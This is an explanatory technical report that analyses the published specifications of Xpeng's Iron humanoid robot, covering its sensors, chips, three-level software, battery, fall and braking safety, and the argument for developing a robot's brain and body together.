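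FTP-1 combines 26 sources of data from 21 kinds of sensor, about 3,000 hours in all, and tests the trained model on 14 tasks with five hardware set-ups at five institutions. That is not much data, since the recordings of human movement used for Iron's walk alone probably run to a similar length. If methods like this work well, Xpeng could start from other people's touch data. Otherwise it has to collect nearly all of its touch data with Iron's own sensors, and might have to repeat part of the work whenever it changes them.

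虎嗅网 describes three other projects from the same period that are relevant to Iron's design. T-Rex and TouchWorld separate slow from fast processing, so that touch can correct a movement without waiting for the part of the model that interprets the scene. Xpeng's division between System 1 and System 0 would allow this too, although the company has not said which level receives the touch signals. TACTIC extends touch from the hand to the whole arm, which is closer to what Xpeng is attempting with sensors on the limbs and hips.

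### The main problem still to solve

After the AI Day, He Xiaopeng told reporters in an interview carried by 东方财富网 that hardware was the hardest part, because the whole body has to be reliable, stable, safe and suitable for mass production. About a week later, he said that touch was the main remaining problem, according to Modern Robotics.

The answers are compatible if the first is about the start of production in January and the second is about what the robot can do afterwards. They also overlap, because touch depends partly on reliable hardware. The sensors sit in or near a skin that stretches, rubs against objects and takes the impact of falls. If each of 1,500 points had a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, a typical robot would lose one or two a year. The software would need to detect dead points and work around them, because a fingertip sensor stuck at zero gives the same reading as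 one touching nothing.

Some of the sensing is also unfinished. 智东西 reports that Xpeng is still developing the sensing of pressure, friction, contact position, shifts in the centre of gravity, impact and slip. But the same article says the robot adjusts its grip when it senses pressure, friction and sliding, so these functions most likely exist in an early form.

### Cameras and the "720-degree" view

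Iron has four cameras and one ultrasonic sensor, according to 智东西. Two of the cameras work as a pair to find the edges and heights of stairs. A third camera and the ultrasonic sensor face backwards and detect people and obstacles behind the robot as part of its emergency braking. Xpeng has not said what the fourth camera does.

A pair of cameras measures distance in the same way as a pair of eyes. A nearby object appears at different positions in the two images, and the shift shrinks as the object moves away:

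distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ shift

If, for example, two cameras are 6.5 cm apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the edge of a step one metre away shifts by 65 pixels between their images, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 1.5 cm. At five metres the shift is only 13 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by nearly 40 cm, more than the depth of a typical stair. A robot with such cameras could place its feet accurately on the next step but could only roughly locate a staircase across the room.

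The ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, which takes about 6 milliseconds to return from an object a metre away. It works in the dark and detects glass, which is common in car showrooms and which a camera can miss. A single sensor gives little information about an object's direction or shape.

Xpeng says that the robot has "720-degree" perception of its surroundings. Chinese companies use the term for panoramas that add a full vertical circle to the 360-degree horizontal one. Robocouture, a website about clothes for robots, interprets the figure for the 2025 Iron as awareness of the full sphere around the machine. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) instead gives the new robot's view as 360 degrees. Even for a full sphere, 720 is inflated, because 360 degrees horizontally and 180 degrees vertically cover every direction.

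Four cameras would need very wide lenses to see the whole sphere at once. If they pointed in four evenly spaced directions, each would need a field of view of about 141 degrees. But the two that measure depth have to face the same way, which leaves only three directions, and three cameras would need at least 180 degrees each. Fisheye lenses that wide exist, but they give fewer pixels per degree, and the robot's shoulders and trunk would still block part of the view. Iron more likely builds up the full picture over time by turning its head and body and storing what its cameras recorded. If so, it could briefly miss a child running up from the side, even though its vision is described as "720-degree".

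### Nine microphones

Iron's nine microphones let it locate a voice and talk with people up to about 5 metres away, according to 智东西. Xpeng has not said where the microphones are. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reported, based on a video He Xiaopeng released, that the 2025 version had its microphone arrays in the head.

The method relies on small differences in when a sound reaches each microphone. If two microphones are 15 cm apart, a voice from directly to one side reaches the far one 0.44 milliseconds after the near one, while a voice from straight ahead reaches both at the same time. Two microphones cannot distinguish a speaker in front from one behind, because the delays are identical, but adding microphones off the line between them resolves the ambiguity.

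The array also helps to pick out one speaker. The software delays each microphone's signal so that the speech lines up and adds the signals together, which strengthens the voice more than it strengthens noise from elsewhere. With nine microphones, the improvement is at most about 9.5 decibels. Speech loses 14 decibels between one metre and five, so the array can make up for about two-thirds of that loss in ideal conditions and less in a showroom with hard floors and glass walls.

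Iron's own footsteps may be a bigger obstacle to hearing. Normal speech measures about 60 decibels at one metre and about 46 at five, quieter than the 52 decibels reported for the robot's walk on stage. Iron would have a better chance of hearing a customer call from across the showroom if it were standing still.

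## Published specifications: the three Turing chips and the software they run

When a customer in a showroom calls to Iron, the software on its three Turing chips must interpret the request, choose a response and keep the robot upright while it responds. Xpeng designed the chip for driving, and most of what the company has disclosed about it concerns cars.

### The chip and its 750 TOPS

Xpeng has moved its current cars from Nvidia processors to Turing chips, and Volkswagen uses the chips in cars for China, according to TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026). Matta reported in *Xpeng bringt 2.250-TOPS-E-Auto, KI-Roboter Iron und fliegendes Auto zur IFA* that Xpeng's L03 car offers up to 2,250 TOPS. Iron therefore has as much total computing power as a well-equipped car, in a body that weighs 62 kg.

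In an April 2025 release that AAP carried, Xpeng said the Turing chip had 40 cores and could run models with 30 billion parameters locally. Cores are units that calculate in parallel. Core counts are a poor way to compare chips, because one maker's core may be a small general-purpose processor and another's a large block of multipliers.

Parameters are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they must be stored in memory the chip can access. Thirty billion parameters take up 30 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits each, or 15 GB at 4 bits each. If Xpeng's claim holds at ordinary precisions, each chip must have access to at least 15 GB of memory.

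The 2,250 TOPS that Electrek reported for the 2025 Iron fits the other evidence better than the conflicting total of 3,000, which CGTN also reported. It works out to 750 TOPS for each of the three chips, the same as in Xpeng's robotaxis, which have four of the chips and 3,000 TOPS, according to TechNode. A total of 3,000 for the Iron would mean 1,000 per chip. Xpeng had also given 3,000 for the first Iron, so the number may have carried over from that robot, or from the robotaxis, which Xpeng presented at the same event as the 2025 Iron.

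Xpeng's launch release, as carried by the Chinese technology news site TechWeb, omits the chip's numerical precision, memory size, memory bandwidth and power draw, all of which affect what the robot can do with 2,250 TOPS.

### Comparison with Nvidia's Jetson Thor

Jetson Thor is a computer for robots that Nvidia put on sale in August 2025. Nvidia advertises a speed of 2,070 trillion operations per second, so one Thor appears to nearly match Iron's three chips combined. That figure assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the corresponding parameters are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations too. Without sparsity, Thor's speed is 1,035 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 517 trillion at 8 bits.

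Xpeng has not said how it counts operations. The table converts its figure to 8-bit operations without sparsity under three possible counting methods, assuming that the Turing chip, like Thor, runs twice as fast when numbers have half as many bits.

| How Xpeng may have counted | One Turing chip | Three Turing chips | Three chips compared with one Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 750 | 2,250 | 4.4 times as fast |
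| 8-bit, with sparsity | 375 | 1,125 | 2.2 times as fast |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 188 | 563 | 1.1 times as fast |

Xpeng said in its 2025 release that the Turing chip had three times the computing power of existing chips. Nvidia's Orin-X, the processor in many of Xpeng's earlier cars, is rated at 254 TOPS at 8 bits, and three times that is 762, close to the 750 given for the Turing chip. If Xpeng was comparing the two chips on the same basis, 750 is an 8-bit figure and the last row of the table is wrong. However, the release did not name the existing chips. The word "effective" in Gasgoo's report does not show whether the figure is 8-bit, because it has no standard definition.

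Nvidia also publishes Thor's memory size (128 GB), memory bandwidth (273 GB per second) and power draw (40 to 130 watts). Power draw matters in a humanoid because nearly all of that power becomes heat inside a padded, skin-covered body. If each Turing chip drew 100 watts under full load, the three together would give off about as much heat as three people sitting still.

### Why TOPS alone does not set the speed

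A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the chip normally has to read every parameter of the model from memory. The memory's bandwidth, meaning how much data it can deliver per second, therefore sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ model size in bytes

The Turing chip's memory bandwidth is unknown, so this estimate uses Thor's 273 GB per second. A model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits occupies 30 GB, so at that bandwidth it could generate at most 9.1 tokens per second (273 ÷ 30).

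| Model | Size | Upper limit at an assumed 273 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 16-bit | 60 GB | 4.6 tokens per second |
| 30 billion parameters, 8-bit | 30 GB | 9.1 tokens per second |
| 30 billion parameters, 4-bit | 15 GB | 18.2 tokens per second |
| 0.65 billion parameters, 8-bit | 0.65 GB | 420 tokens per second |

The arithmetic would take almost no time. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 60 billion operations for the larger model. At 750 TOPS, a chip could do that 12,500 times a second. Because the memory supports only nine tokens a second, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore double the speed limit, but more TOPS would not speed up the answer.

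Nine tokens a second is enough for speech, since a person speaking English at 150 words a minute produces three or four tokens a second. It becomes a problem if the model has to reason before it speaks, because 100 tokens of planning would keep the customer waiting for 11 seconds.

Engineers can partly get around the limit by using a model that needs only a fraction of its parameters for each token, or by having a small model draft several tokens for a large one to check in a single pass. Three chips with separate memories could also share the reading, which would raise the limit to about 27 tokens per second if they lost no time exchanging results. Xpeng has not said how Iron's chips divide the work or how large a model the robot runs.

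A higher TOPS figure does help with processing images. A model can process all the tokens from a picture together, so the chip reads the parameters only once for thousands of tokens. If Iron's four cameras produced 4,000 tokens between them, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 0.32 seconds of arithmetic at 750 TOPS, about three times as long as it would take to read the parameters.

*TuringPAI* (2026), a paper by Xpeng's Foundation Model Team, shows that software can matter as much as the chip. The team adapted a small model with 0.65 billion parameters for both driving and robot arms, and tested it on a single Orin-X chip. With TensorRT, Nvidia's standard software for running models, the main part of the driving model took 344 milliseconds per pass using 32-bit numbers. Xpeng's own software took 70 milliseconds on the same chip, with most of the calculation in 8-bit and 16-bit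 numbers.

TensorRT took 180 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers, but the model's output differed so much from the original that the team rejected this option. Xpeng's software kept the most sensitive steps at 32 bits and merged others to reduce memory traffic. The comparison probably favors Xpeng, because the company tuned its software for this one model and the version of TensorRT dates from 2023. Even so, the fivefold gain exceeds the threefold difference in rated TOPS between an Orin-X and a Turing chip.

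The team also gave the model less to process. The driving version takes four successive frames from seven cameras and condenses the four frames into about 30% as many tokens as there are patches in one frame. The language model receives these tokens instead of every patch of every frame, a 13-fold reduction. The errors in the predicted path stayed within 1.2% of those of the version that used all the patches.

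### How a request moves through the three levels

At the Guangzhou motor show, which opened on 27 November, eight Irons greeted visitors, guided them around Xpeng's stand and explained the cars, according to 爱范儿's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026). Someone working on the stand might tell one of the robots, "Show this visitor the car." Xpeng has described what each level of its software does but has not published a complete example, so the following sequence is a reconstruction.

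System 2 has to interpret the request. Iron's IRON VLM model combines vision, sound and context, and could work out that "this visitor" is the woman next to the colleague and "the car" is the one she has been looking at. 智东西 reports that Iron can also remember returning customers and what they said. If she asked about luggage space last time, System 2 might plan to lead her to the boot, explain how much it holds and take questions.

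System 1 receives the first step of the plan, which is to lead her to the back of the car. It chooses a path between the other visitors, a walking speed she can match and a gesture to invite her along. These choices depend on the robot's body as well as its surroundings. For example, if the robot is holding a brochure in its right hand, it should point with its left.

System 0 compares each joint's actual movement with the intended one and keeps correcting the difference, so the robot can raise an arm while walking without tipping over.

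If the raised hand brushes against the visitor's bag, the arm joints sense the resistance, and System 0 can let the arm give way immediately. System 1 then receives the contact information and lowers the hand or moves the robot further from her. If a crowd blocks the way to the boot, System 1 reports that it cannot find a path, and System 2 could start with the driver's seat instead. Iron can also ask an administrator for help when it meets an obstacle during a task.

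Xpeng calls System 2 the brain, System 1 the cerebellum and System 0 instinct, according to *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0* (杨, 2026). The cerebellum is the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. The comparison is loose, because System 1 also chooses which movement to make. The numbered names come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman popularised "System 1" for fast, intuitive thought and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought.

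### How often each level updates

Splitting the work this way lets each level run at its own speed. 新浪科技's *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026) describes System 2 as working over longer periods, System 1 as fast and System 0 as even more immediate. Neither that article nor Xpeng's launch release gives a rate in updates per second.

The closest published figures for the software's speed come from *TuringPAI*. Its driving version produces 12 paths a second in a car. In the version for robot arms, the stages the team timed add up to 168 milliseconds, which would allow about six updates a second. Both figures are for a single Orin-X chip, so neither shows how fast Iron's software runs on Turing chips.

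Six updates a second would be far too few for balance. A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and at Iron's height an uncorrected lean grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds. In the 168 milliseconds between updates, it would grow by 74%, compared with 0.3% in one millisecond. A slow model can still choose the robot's actions if it plans a short series of movements at a time and a faster controller carries them out.

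Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, uses the same three names and does publish rates. Its Helix system had only Systems 2 and 1 when it appeared in February 2025. Figure added System 0 in Helix 02, which it presented in January 2026, ten months before Xpeng's announcement.

| Level | Task in Iron | Iron's rate | Task in Helix | Helix's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | goals, memory and planning | unpublished | understanding scenes and language | 7–9 per second (2025 version) |
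| System 1 | choice of actions | unpublished | turning sensor data into whole-body movements | 200 per second |
| System 0 | real-time control | unpublished | balance, contact and coordination | 1,000 per second |

Helix 02's System 0 is a neural network with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Xpeng also used human movement to train Iron's walk, but it has not said whether Iron's System 0 as a whole is a neural network, conventional control software or a mixture. The shared names therefore show that the two companies divide the problem in a similar way, but they reveal little about how similar the software is.

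### "Strong edge, weak cloud"

Xpeng describes Iron's computing as "strong edge, weak cloud", where the edge is the robot and the cloud is a remote data centre. The three chips run the large models and the whole-body control on the robot, which Xpeng says balances quick responses, privacy and running cost.

Iron can still navigate if the network fails, for example. It builds a map when it first walks through a new building, then uses the map to recognise its surroundings and plan routes. Xpeng has not published a full list of what does need a connection. Software updates, new skills from its planned online store and alerts to a remote administrator must need one. Answering questions about today's prices or the cars in stock would require access to the dealer's records.

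It is less clear whether the robot answers difficult general questions onboard. "Weak cloud" is consistent with a larger model in a data centre answering some of them. Anyone with access to the robot could check by asking it the same questions with and without a network connection.

Local processing is essential for balance, because a wireless connection can drop out for a second or two, long enough for a robot to fall. It is also useful for walking around people. If a request to the cloud added 50 milliseconds, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel another 5 cm before it could react. The same delay would be hard to notice in conversation, and a cloud model could finish a long answer sooner, because data-centre chips have much faster memory and could generate far more than nine tokens a second.

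A robot that interprets its camera images locally does not have to send continuous video of the showroom to Xpeng. Gasgoo reports that Iron also has a dedicated onboard security key to protect information. Such a key can stop outsiders from reading the data, but it doesn't determine which data the owner or Xpeng may collect.

Several of Iron's planned features depend on collecting data. The robot stores customers' appearance and links it to their earlier conversations. It also produces a report at the end of each working day. A robot in a different showroom could recognise the same customer only if the two machines shared their records.

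Xpeng also wants its robots to improve through work in real shops, and 新浪科技 describes a cycle in which machines send data back to the cloud to improve the models there. That data could be short, anonymised clips or full recordings of customers, which would affect privacy very differently. Xpeng does not specify in its launch release which recordings leave the robot, how long it keeps them or whether customers can refuse.

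A company that runs its models in the cloud pays for data-centre time whenever a robot is working. If the models run on the robot, most of the cost comes earlier, when the company installs three chips in each one. The electricity costs little by comparison. Even if the chips drew 300 watts throughout a ten-hour day, they would use 3 kilowatt-hours, worth roughly two yuan at typical Chinese prices. That power draw would matter more because it shortens the time the robot can work between charges.

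Customers may not benefit from the saving. He Xiaopeng plans to charge for software and for tokens by subscription, partly because he does not expect one-off hardware sales to support lasting growth. If Iron generates the tokens on its own chips, customers would be paying mainly for permission to use a computer already in the robot. If the tokens come from a data centre, Iron relies on the cloud more than the slogan implies. Xpeng plans to publish its prices at the official launch in 2027.

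The cloud also has a large role in training. Xpeng's WorldGPT model learns from several kinds of machine, including cars, robot arms, drones and boats, but is too large to run on any of them. Xpeng therefore trains a smaller model for each machine to reproduce what WorldGPT has learned, a process called distillation. The smaller model can work without a connection, but a major improvement would still begin in a data centre and reach the robot as an update.

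### What the cars and the robot share

Xpeng calls the design that covers both its cars and Iron the Turing Physical AI Architecture, or VLA 3.0. Monika reports that the cars and the robot share computing, data infrastructure, and control and safety technology, while each keeps its specialised abilities. Xpeng expects this sharing to save development work. Separately, it makes the broader argument that a robot's brain and body have to develop together.

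The Turing chip is the most obvious part that Iron shares with Xpeng's cars. The robot team also reuses the car business's tools for processing data and evaluating models. System 1 starts from the cars' second-generation VLA.

Xpeng's cars and Iron also share an image encoder, the part of a model that converts pictures into tokens, which the company's Foundation Model Team describes in *TuringViT* (2026). An ordinary encoder compares every patch of an image with every other patch, so doubling the image's width and height produces four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons. TuringViT replaces most of these comparisons with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches, so the same change requires about four times as much computation. This helps a car read distant signs and a robot see small objects without long delays.

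*TuringPAI* describes driving and robot-arm models that start from the same trained network, with a different output stage added to each. The driving version predicts 72 positions for the car over the next six seconds. The robot version produces arm movements, and it completed 96.8% of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling exercises. This shows that one network can be the basis for both uses, but the score alone doesn't show whether learning to drive made the robot better at handling objects.

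In 2025 Xpeng described three models in Iron, called VLT, VLA and VLM. The VLT ("vision-language-task") model reasons through tasks, a role similar to System 2's, and the VLA's role is similar to System 1's. Xpeng has not explained whether the new levels contain updated versions of these models or replacements for them, so it is unclear how much of Iron's software is new.

Xpeng can probably reuse least from its cars in System 0. A car's software controls steering, acceleration and braking on a four-wheeled body, whereas Iron has 76 degrees of freedom and must balance on two feet. If a car's software fails, the car stays upright and a backup can often bring it to a stop. Iron will fall if its software stops mid-step, unless something else takes over the joints.

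## Published specifications: battery, charging and protection from harm

Iron could fall mid-step if its battery ran out, just as it could if its software failed. Xpeng says Iron's solid-state battery is safer than an ordinary one and stores more energy for its weight.

### Fully or partly solid

In an ordinary lithium battery, lithium ions move between the electrodes through a liquid electrolyte, which can burn. An all-solid-state battery uses a solid electrolyte instead. A semi-solid battery keeps some liquid, partly because liquid fills the tiny gaps that a solid leaves at the surface of the electrodes.

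Xpeng announced in November 2025 that Iron would be the first robot with an all-solid-state battery. On 28 October 2026, Xpeng vice-president Gu Jie said that small batches of Iron's battery had been produced, but the financial news outlet 第一财经, in *小鹏机器人固态电池小批量量产* (2026), quotes him as calling it "solid-state" rather than "all-solid-state".

Between those dates, 凤凰网 relayed a report by the trade outlet 极片Lab that Xpeng had chosen a semi-solid battery from a second-tier manufacturer. Xpeng had reportedly tried and failed to buy all-solid-state batteries from BYD, Gotion High-tech and CALB. Zeng Yuqun, chairman of the battery maker CATL, had recently rated the technology's maturity at level 4 out of 9.

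Iron's battery is therefore probably semi-solid. The report is second-hand and Xpeng has not confirmed it, but it would explain why the company dropped the word "all". The claimed energy density of just over 300 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) does not show which type of battery Iron has, because the Chinese carmaker NIO already uses semi-solid cells rated at 360 Wh/kg.

The difference matters most for fire safety. If damage connects the two electrodes inside a cell, the cell heats up, and the heat can set off reactions that produce more heat, a process called thermal runaway. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Gu said that the battery's design prevents thermal runaway and that the battery withstands impact and nail-penetration tests. A nail driven through a cell connects the electrodes in this way. A semi-solid cell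 can also pass a nail test, but it contains some liquid that may burn.

### How much energy the battery holds

Xpeng says the battery stores 30% more energy than a conventional lithium battery of the same weight. If Iron's battery stores 300 Wh/kg, the conventional one stores about 231 Wh/kg, a plausible figure for a good cell with a liquid electrolyte.

Gu's claim in October was larger than the November one. He said the battery was about 30% lighter and had about 30% more capacity. Together, those figures would mean 86% more energy per kilogram (1.3 ÷ 0.7), and the battery he was comparing it with would store only about 162 Wh/kg. He may have used a cheaper type of battery for comparison, or he may have presented two alternative benefits as if they came together.

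Xpeng has not published the battery's capacity or weight. It is also unclear whether the 300 Wh/kg figure applies to a single cell or to the whole pack, which stores less per kilogram because it includes a casing, wiring and electronics.

Xpeng says 20 minutes of charging gives Iron 1.5 hours of work, so the charger has to supply energy at least 4.5 times as fast as the robot uses it. The table gives rough estimates of what this would require at three assumed levels of average power use, ignoring losses.

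| Average power use while working | Energy for 1.5 hours | Charging power needed | Battery weight for that energy at 300 Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 300 Wh | 900 W | 1 kg |
| 400 W | 600 Wh | 1,800 W | 2 kg |
| 600 W | 900 Wh | 2,700 W | 3 kg |

An ordinary 10-amp socket in China supplies about 2,200 watts, enough for the first two cases but not the third. The battery may be larger than the figures in the table, since a 20-minute charge might not fill it. If the charge took it from 10% to 80%, for example, a full battery would last a little over two hours.

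### Can Iron work around the clock?

Xpeng advertises that Iron can work 24 hours a day, seven days a week. A single robot that alternated 90 minutes of work with 20 minutes of charging would work about 82% of the time, or 19.6 hours a day. If it spent five of the 90 minutes walking to and from the charger, it would work about 18.5 hours a day.

智东西 reports that the robot finds the charger by itself, lines up with it using a camera in its head, and can charge standing or sitting. Sitting should be better when nobody needs the robot, because it would not use energy to balance. Xpeng has not said whether Iron can answer questions while it charges standing up. If it can, a greeter next to the charger could be available nearly all day. For a job that involves walking, an employer would need a second robot to cover the charging breaks.

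Battery wear may be a bigger obstacle than the breaks. Working around the clock would require about 13 charges a day. If each charge filled the battery and the cells lasted 1,000 full charges, they would wear out in about 76 days. A battery twice as large would last about five months, since each charge would use only half its capacity. Xpeng has not published how many charges the battery can take or the price of a new one. An employer would need both figures to work out the cost of a night shift.

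Showroom work is much less demanding. In a ten-hour day, Iron would take about five charging breaks, and it could charge overnight. He Xiaopeng said it can withstand splashes but not rain, so it would have to stay indoors in wet weather.

### What happens when Iron falls

If somebody pushes Iron, Xpeng's fall protection first shifts the robot's posture to bring its weight back over its feet, and the robot can use both hands to support itself. If it cannot recover, it bends its knees and tries to cushion the landing. It then checks itself for faults. If it finds nothing serious, it stands up and goes back to work. Otherwise it cuts its own power and calls an administrator.

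Xpeng says this system reduces the energy of the impact by about 40%. Suppose Iron's centre of mass is 0.95 m above the floor when it stands and 0.10 m when it lies flat. The energy released by a fall is then:

energy = mass × gravity × drop = 62 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.85 m ≈ 517 joules

A 40% cut in the energy of the fall would leave about 310 joules, as if the same body had dropped 51 cm instead of 85 cm. The joints can absorb the difference if their motors resist while the knees bend, much as leg muscles do when a person sits down slowly.

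If Iron toppled like a stiff plank, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. With 40% less energy, it would still hit at about 5.5 metres per second, because energy depends on the square of speed. That reduction could save the robot from an expensive repair, but a child underneath would still be in serious danger. Xpeng has not said how it measured the 40%, or whether the figure applies to backward falls, in which the knees and hands can do less to soften the impact.

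Xpeng says Iron also keeps hold of objects during a collision. This is useful if someone bumps into a robot carrying a glass, but it conflicts with using both hands to break a fall. If the robot lost its balance while shaking a customer's hand, holding on could pull the customer down too. Xpeng has not explained when the robot lets go.

### Braking for people

Xpeng has adapted automatic emergency braking from its cars for a robot that walks among people. It says Iron can stop within one second at the fastest. If the robot is walking at 1 metre per second, a slow human pace, and brakes evenly over that second, it travels 50 cm before stopping. If it needs the first 0.2 seconds to react, it travels 60 cm. A customer walking towards Iron at the same speed would cover a metre while the robot stopped, so the two would need to start at least 1.5 m apart.

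A car can brake as hard as its tyres grip, but a walking robot that stopped its legs abruptly would pitch forwards. It has to put a foot far enough ahead to catch its own momentum:

distance ahead = speed × √(height of centre of mass ÷ gravity)

This comes to about 31 cm for Iron at 1 metre per second. If a child is standing where that foot needs to go, the robot has to step sideways or risk a fall. The phrase "at the fastest" suggests that some stops take longer, perhaps because one foot is already in the air when the robot detects the person.

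Braking too readily would also be a problem, because somebody is nearly always within a metre of the robot in a busy showroom, and Xpeng wants it to keep working safely in such conditions. A false-alarm rate would help to show whether it can.

### Protecting fingers

A bending elbow can squeeze a finger between the forearm and the upper arm, even with skin over the joints. 凤凰网 reports that the robot has precise control of contact force and pinch protection that responds within milliseconds.

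This claim can be judged against ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It limits a steady squeeze on an adult's hand or fingers to 140 newtons and treats the hand as a spring that takes 75 newtons to compress by one millimetre. If the gap closes at 10 cm per second, the force reaches the limit after about 19 milliseconds.

A robot that stopped the joint within 5 milliseconds would therefore squeeze the finger with about 38 newtons. At 50 milliseconds the calculated force would be 375 newtons, far above the limit, though either time could be described as a matter of milliseconds. The padding on Iron's arms would allow somewhat more time to stop. A child's finger would probably need a lower limit, since the specification is for adult workers.

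### Emergency stops and duplicate lines

People can stop Iron with an app, physical buttons or a remote control that has an emergency stop, according to Gasgoo. Xpeng calls these methods independent. Staff with the remote could stop a robot that is behaving dangerously from a distance, but a customer without the app or the remote would have to use a button, which probably means coming within the robot's reach.

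Under IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, an emergency stop must cut power to the motors, either immediately or after a controlled halt. An arm bolted to a factory floor can lock its brakes and stay in place, but a standing humanoid falls over without power, so it would be safer for Iron to kneel or sit before its motors switch off. Xpeng has described a soft fall with bent knees, but it has not said whether an emergency stop triggers it.

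Iron also has two communication paths, so one can take over if the other fails. This is a sensible precaution because the robot's cables may bend thousands of times a day. If each path had a 1% chance of failing in a year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.01%. The real risk is higher because a hard fall could damage both at once. A second path also would not help if a motor failed, and Xpeng has not said whether the battery and chips have backups.

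Xpeng describes the security key inside the robot mainly as a privacy measure. The key could also prevent physical harm if the robot used it to reject commands and software updates from strangers, but this protection would depend largely on whether each robot has its own key. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that nearby attackers could use Bluetooth to take over several models made by Unitree, another Chinese robot maker. The robots all used the same built-in key, so anyone who extracted it from one could use it against the others.

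### Safety standards

Few safety standards deal specifically with robots that have to balance. The standard closest to Iron's showroom job is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that serve people. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and would be more relevant if Iron went back to factory work.

In 2025 a working group at the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It addresses the central problem with Iron's emergency stops, which is that switching off a balancing robot can create a new danger. But the standard is for industrial settings, and a family shopping for a car doesn't know to keep clear of a robot as a trained worker does. That same year, a study group at the engineering association IEEE also named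 stability as one of the main gaps in humanoid standards. In February 2026 China published a national framework for humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. Such frameworks mostly set out which standards a country needs, and the detailed requirements come later.

At the AI Day, Xpeng described its own factory tests as "automotive-grade" but did not claim that Iron meets any of these standards. Carmakers' tests are demanding about heat, vibration and wear, which all matter to a robot, but they do not cover staying upright on two legs or shaking hands.

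Xpeng will need to be more specific if it sells Iron in Europe as part of the worldwide rollout planned for the second half of 2027. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and document how they have reduced them.

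## Research evidence on developing a robot's brain and body together

Iron can soften a fall only if its software, knees and padding work together. Xpeng bases a general rule about developing robots on dependencies like this.

### What Xpeng claims

In a Chinese text carried by 东方财富网, Xpeng predicts that the next major breakthrough in physical AI (AI that acts through machines such as cars and robots) will come from the heart, brain, cerebellum, perception and body evolving together. The brain corresponds to System 2 of Xpeng's software and the cerebellum to System 1. Xpeng doesn't explain in the text what the heart is, though the battery is an obvious candidate.

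He Xiaopeng expects isolated in-house work on hardware or software to become less and less valuable in robotics. Companies may instead need to develop everything from the chip to the body themselves, combine technology from different products, and manufacture worldwide. Pandaily, an English-language site about Chinese technology, also focused its report on the brain and body evolving together, according to Le Fil Robotique's *À l'AI Day 2026 de XPeng, He Xiaopeng affirme que le cerveau* (2026), an AI-written French summary.

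Even if a robot's brain and body are best developed together, one company doesn't have to make both. A company that makes AI models and a company that makes robot hands can develop a robot together under contract, much as Xpeng and Volkswagen develop cars together.

Xpeng said it had designed the 2025 Iron "from the inside out" (由内而生), a slogan about how to build the body. Its 2026 claim extends that idea to the software.

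### Three possible meanings

"Evolving together" could refer to three different practices:

- **Joint engineering:** The people writing the software for a robot hand say they need to detect slip, and the mechanical engineers make room for suitable sensors in the fingertips.
- **Own-body training:** The hand is already finished, and a model learns to use it from recordings made with that hand.
- **Automatic co-design:** A program varies the number and length of the fingers, trains a controller for each version and keeps the combinations that work best.

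Xpeng describes training the robot on its own body. It also calls for software, models, control and hardware to be designed together, and says that feedback from the body helps to optimise the whole system. It does not mention any algorithm that changes the robot's shape.

The "recursive self-improvement" that the text attributes to Xpeng's driving model refers to AI agents that run the model's training cycle on their own, not to automatic co-design. Xpeng says the agents have made training 10 to 12 times faster since version 6.4.0 of the model.

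A better body and a better controller can each help separately, so a robot that improves after changes to both does not prove that joint development works. The relevant quantity is the extra gain from the combination:

joint gain = gain from both − gain from the body alone − gain from the controller alone

The success rates in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| | Old controller | New controller |
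|---|---|---|
| Old body | 50% | 60% |
| New body | 55% | 80% |

The new body alone adds 5 percentage points and the new controller alone adds 10, but together they add 30. The joint gain is the 15 points beyond the sum of the separate gains. If the result with both were 65%, two teams working independently could have achieved it.

### Bodies that make control easier

Some of the best evidence for joint engineering comes from walking robots. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), Collins and colleagues described machines whose legs swing forward largely like pendulums. The motors only have to replace the energy lost at each step, so the controller can be very simple. The researchers compared robots by their cost of transport:

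cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance)

A walking robot from Cornell University had a cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance) of about 0.2, similar to a walking person's, compared with an estimated 3.2 for Honda's humanoid Asimo. At 1 metre per second, a robot of Iron's weight would use about 120 watts at the lower figure and 1,950 watts at the higher one. However, Asimo could turn and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could do little except walk forwards on level ground. The two robots also differed in so many other ways that the comparison doesn't show how much energy was saved by matching the body to its controller.

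Bjelonic and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Learning-Based Design and Control for Quadrupedal Robots With Parallel-Elastic Actuators* (2023). They added springs to the knees of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A spring can take some load off a motor, but only if its stiffness suits the robot's gait, and the best gait depends on the spring. The team therefore trained one controller to walk the robot with many springs, then used it to search for the best spring.

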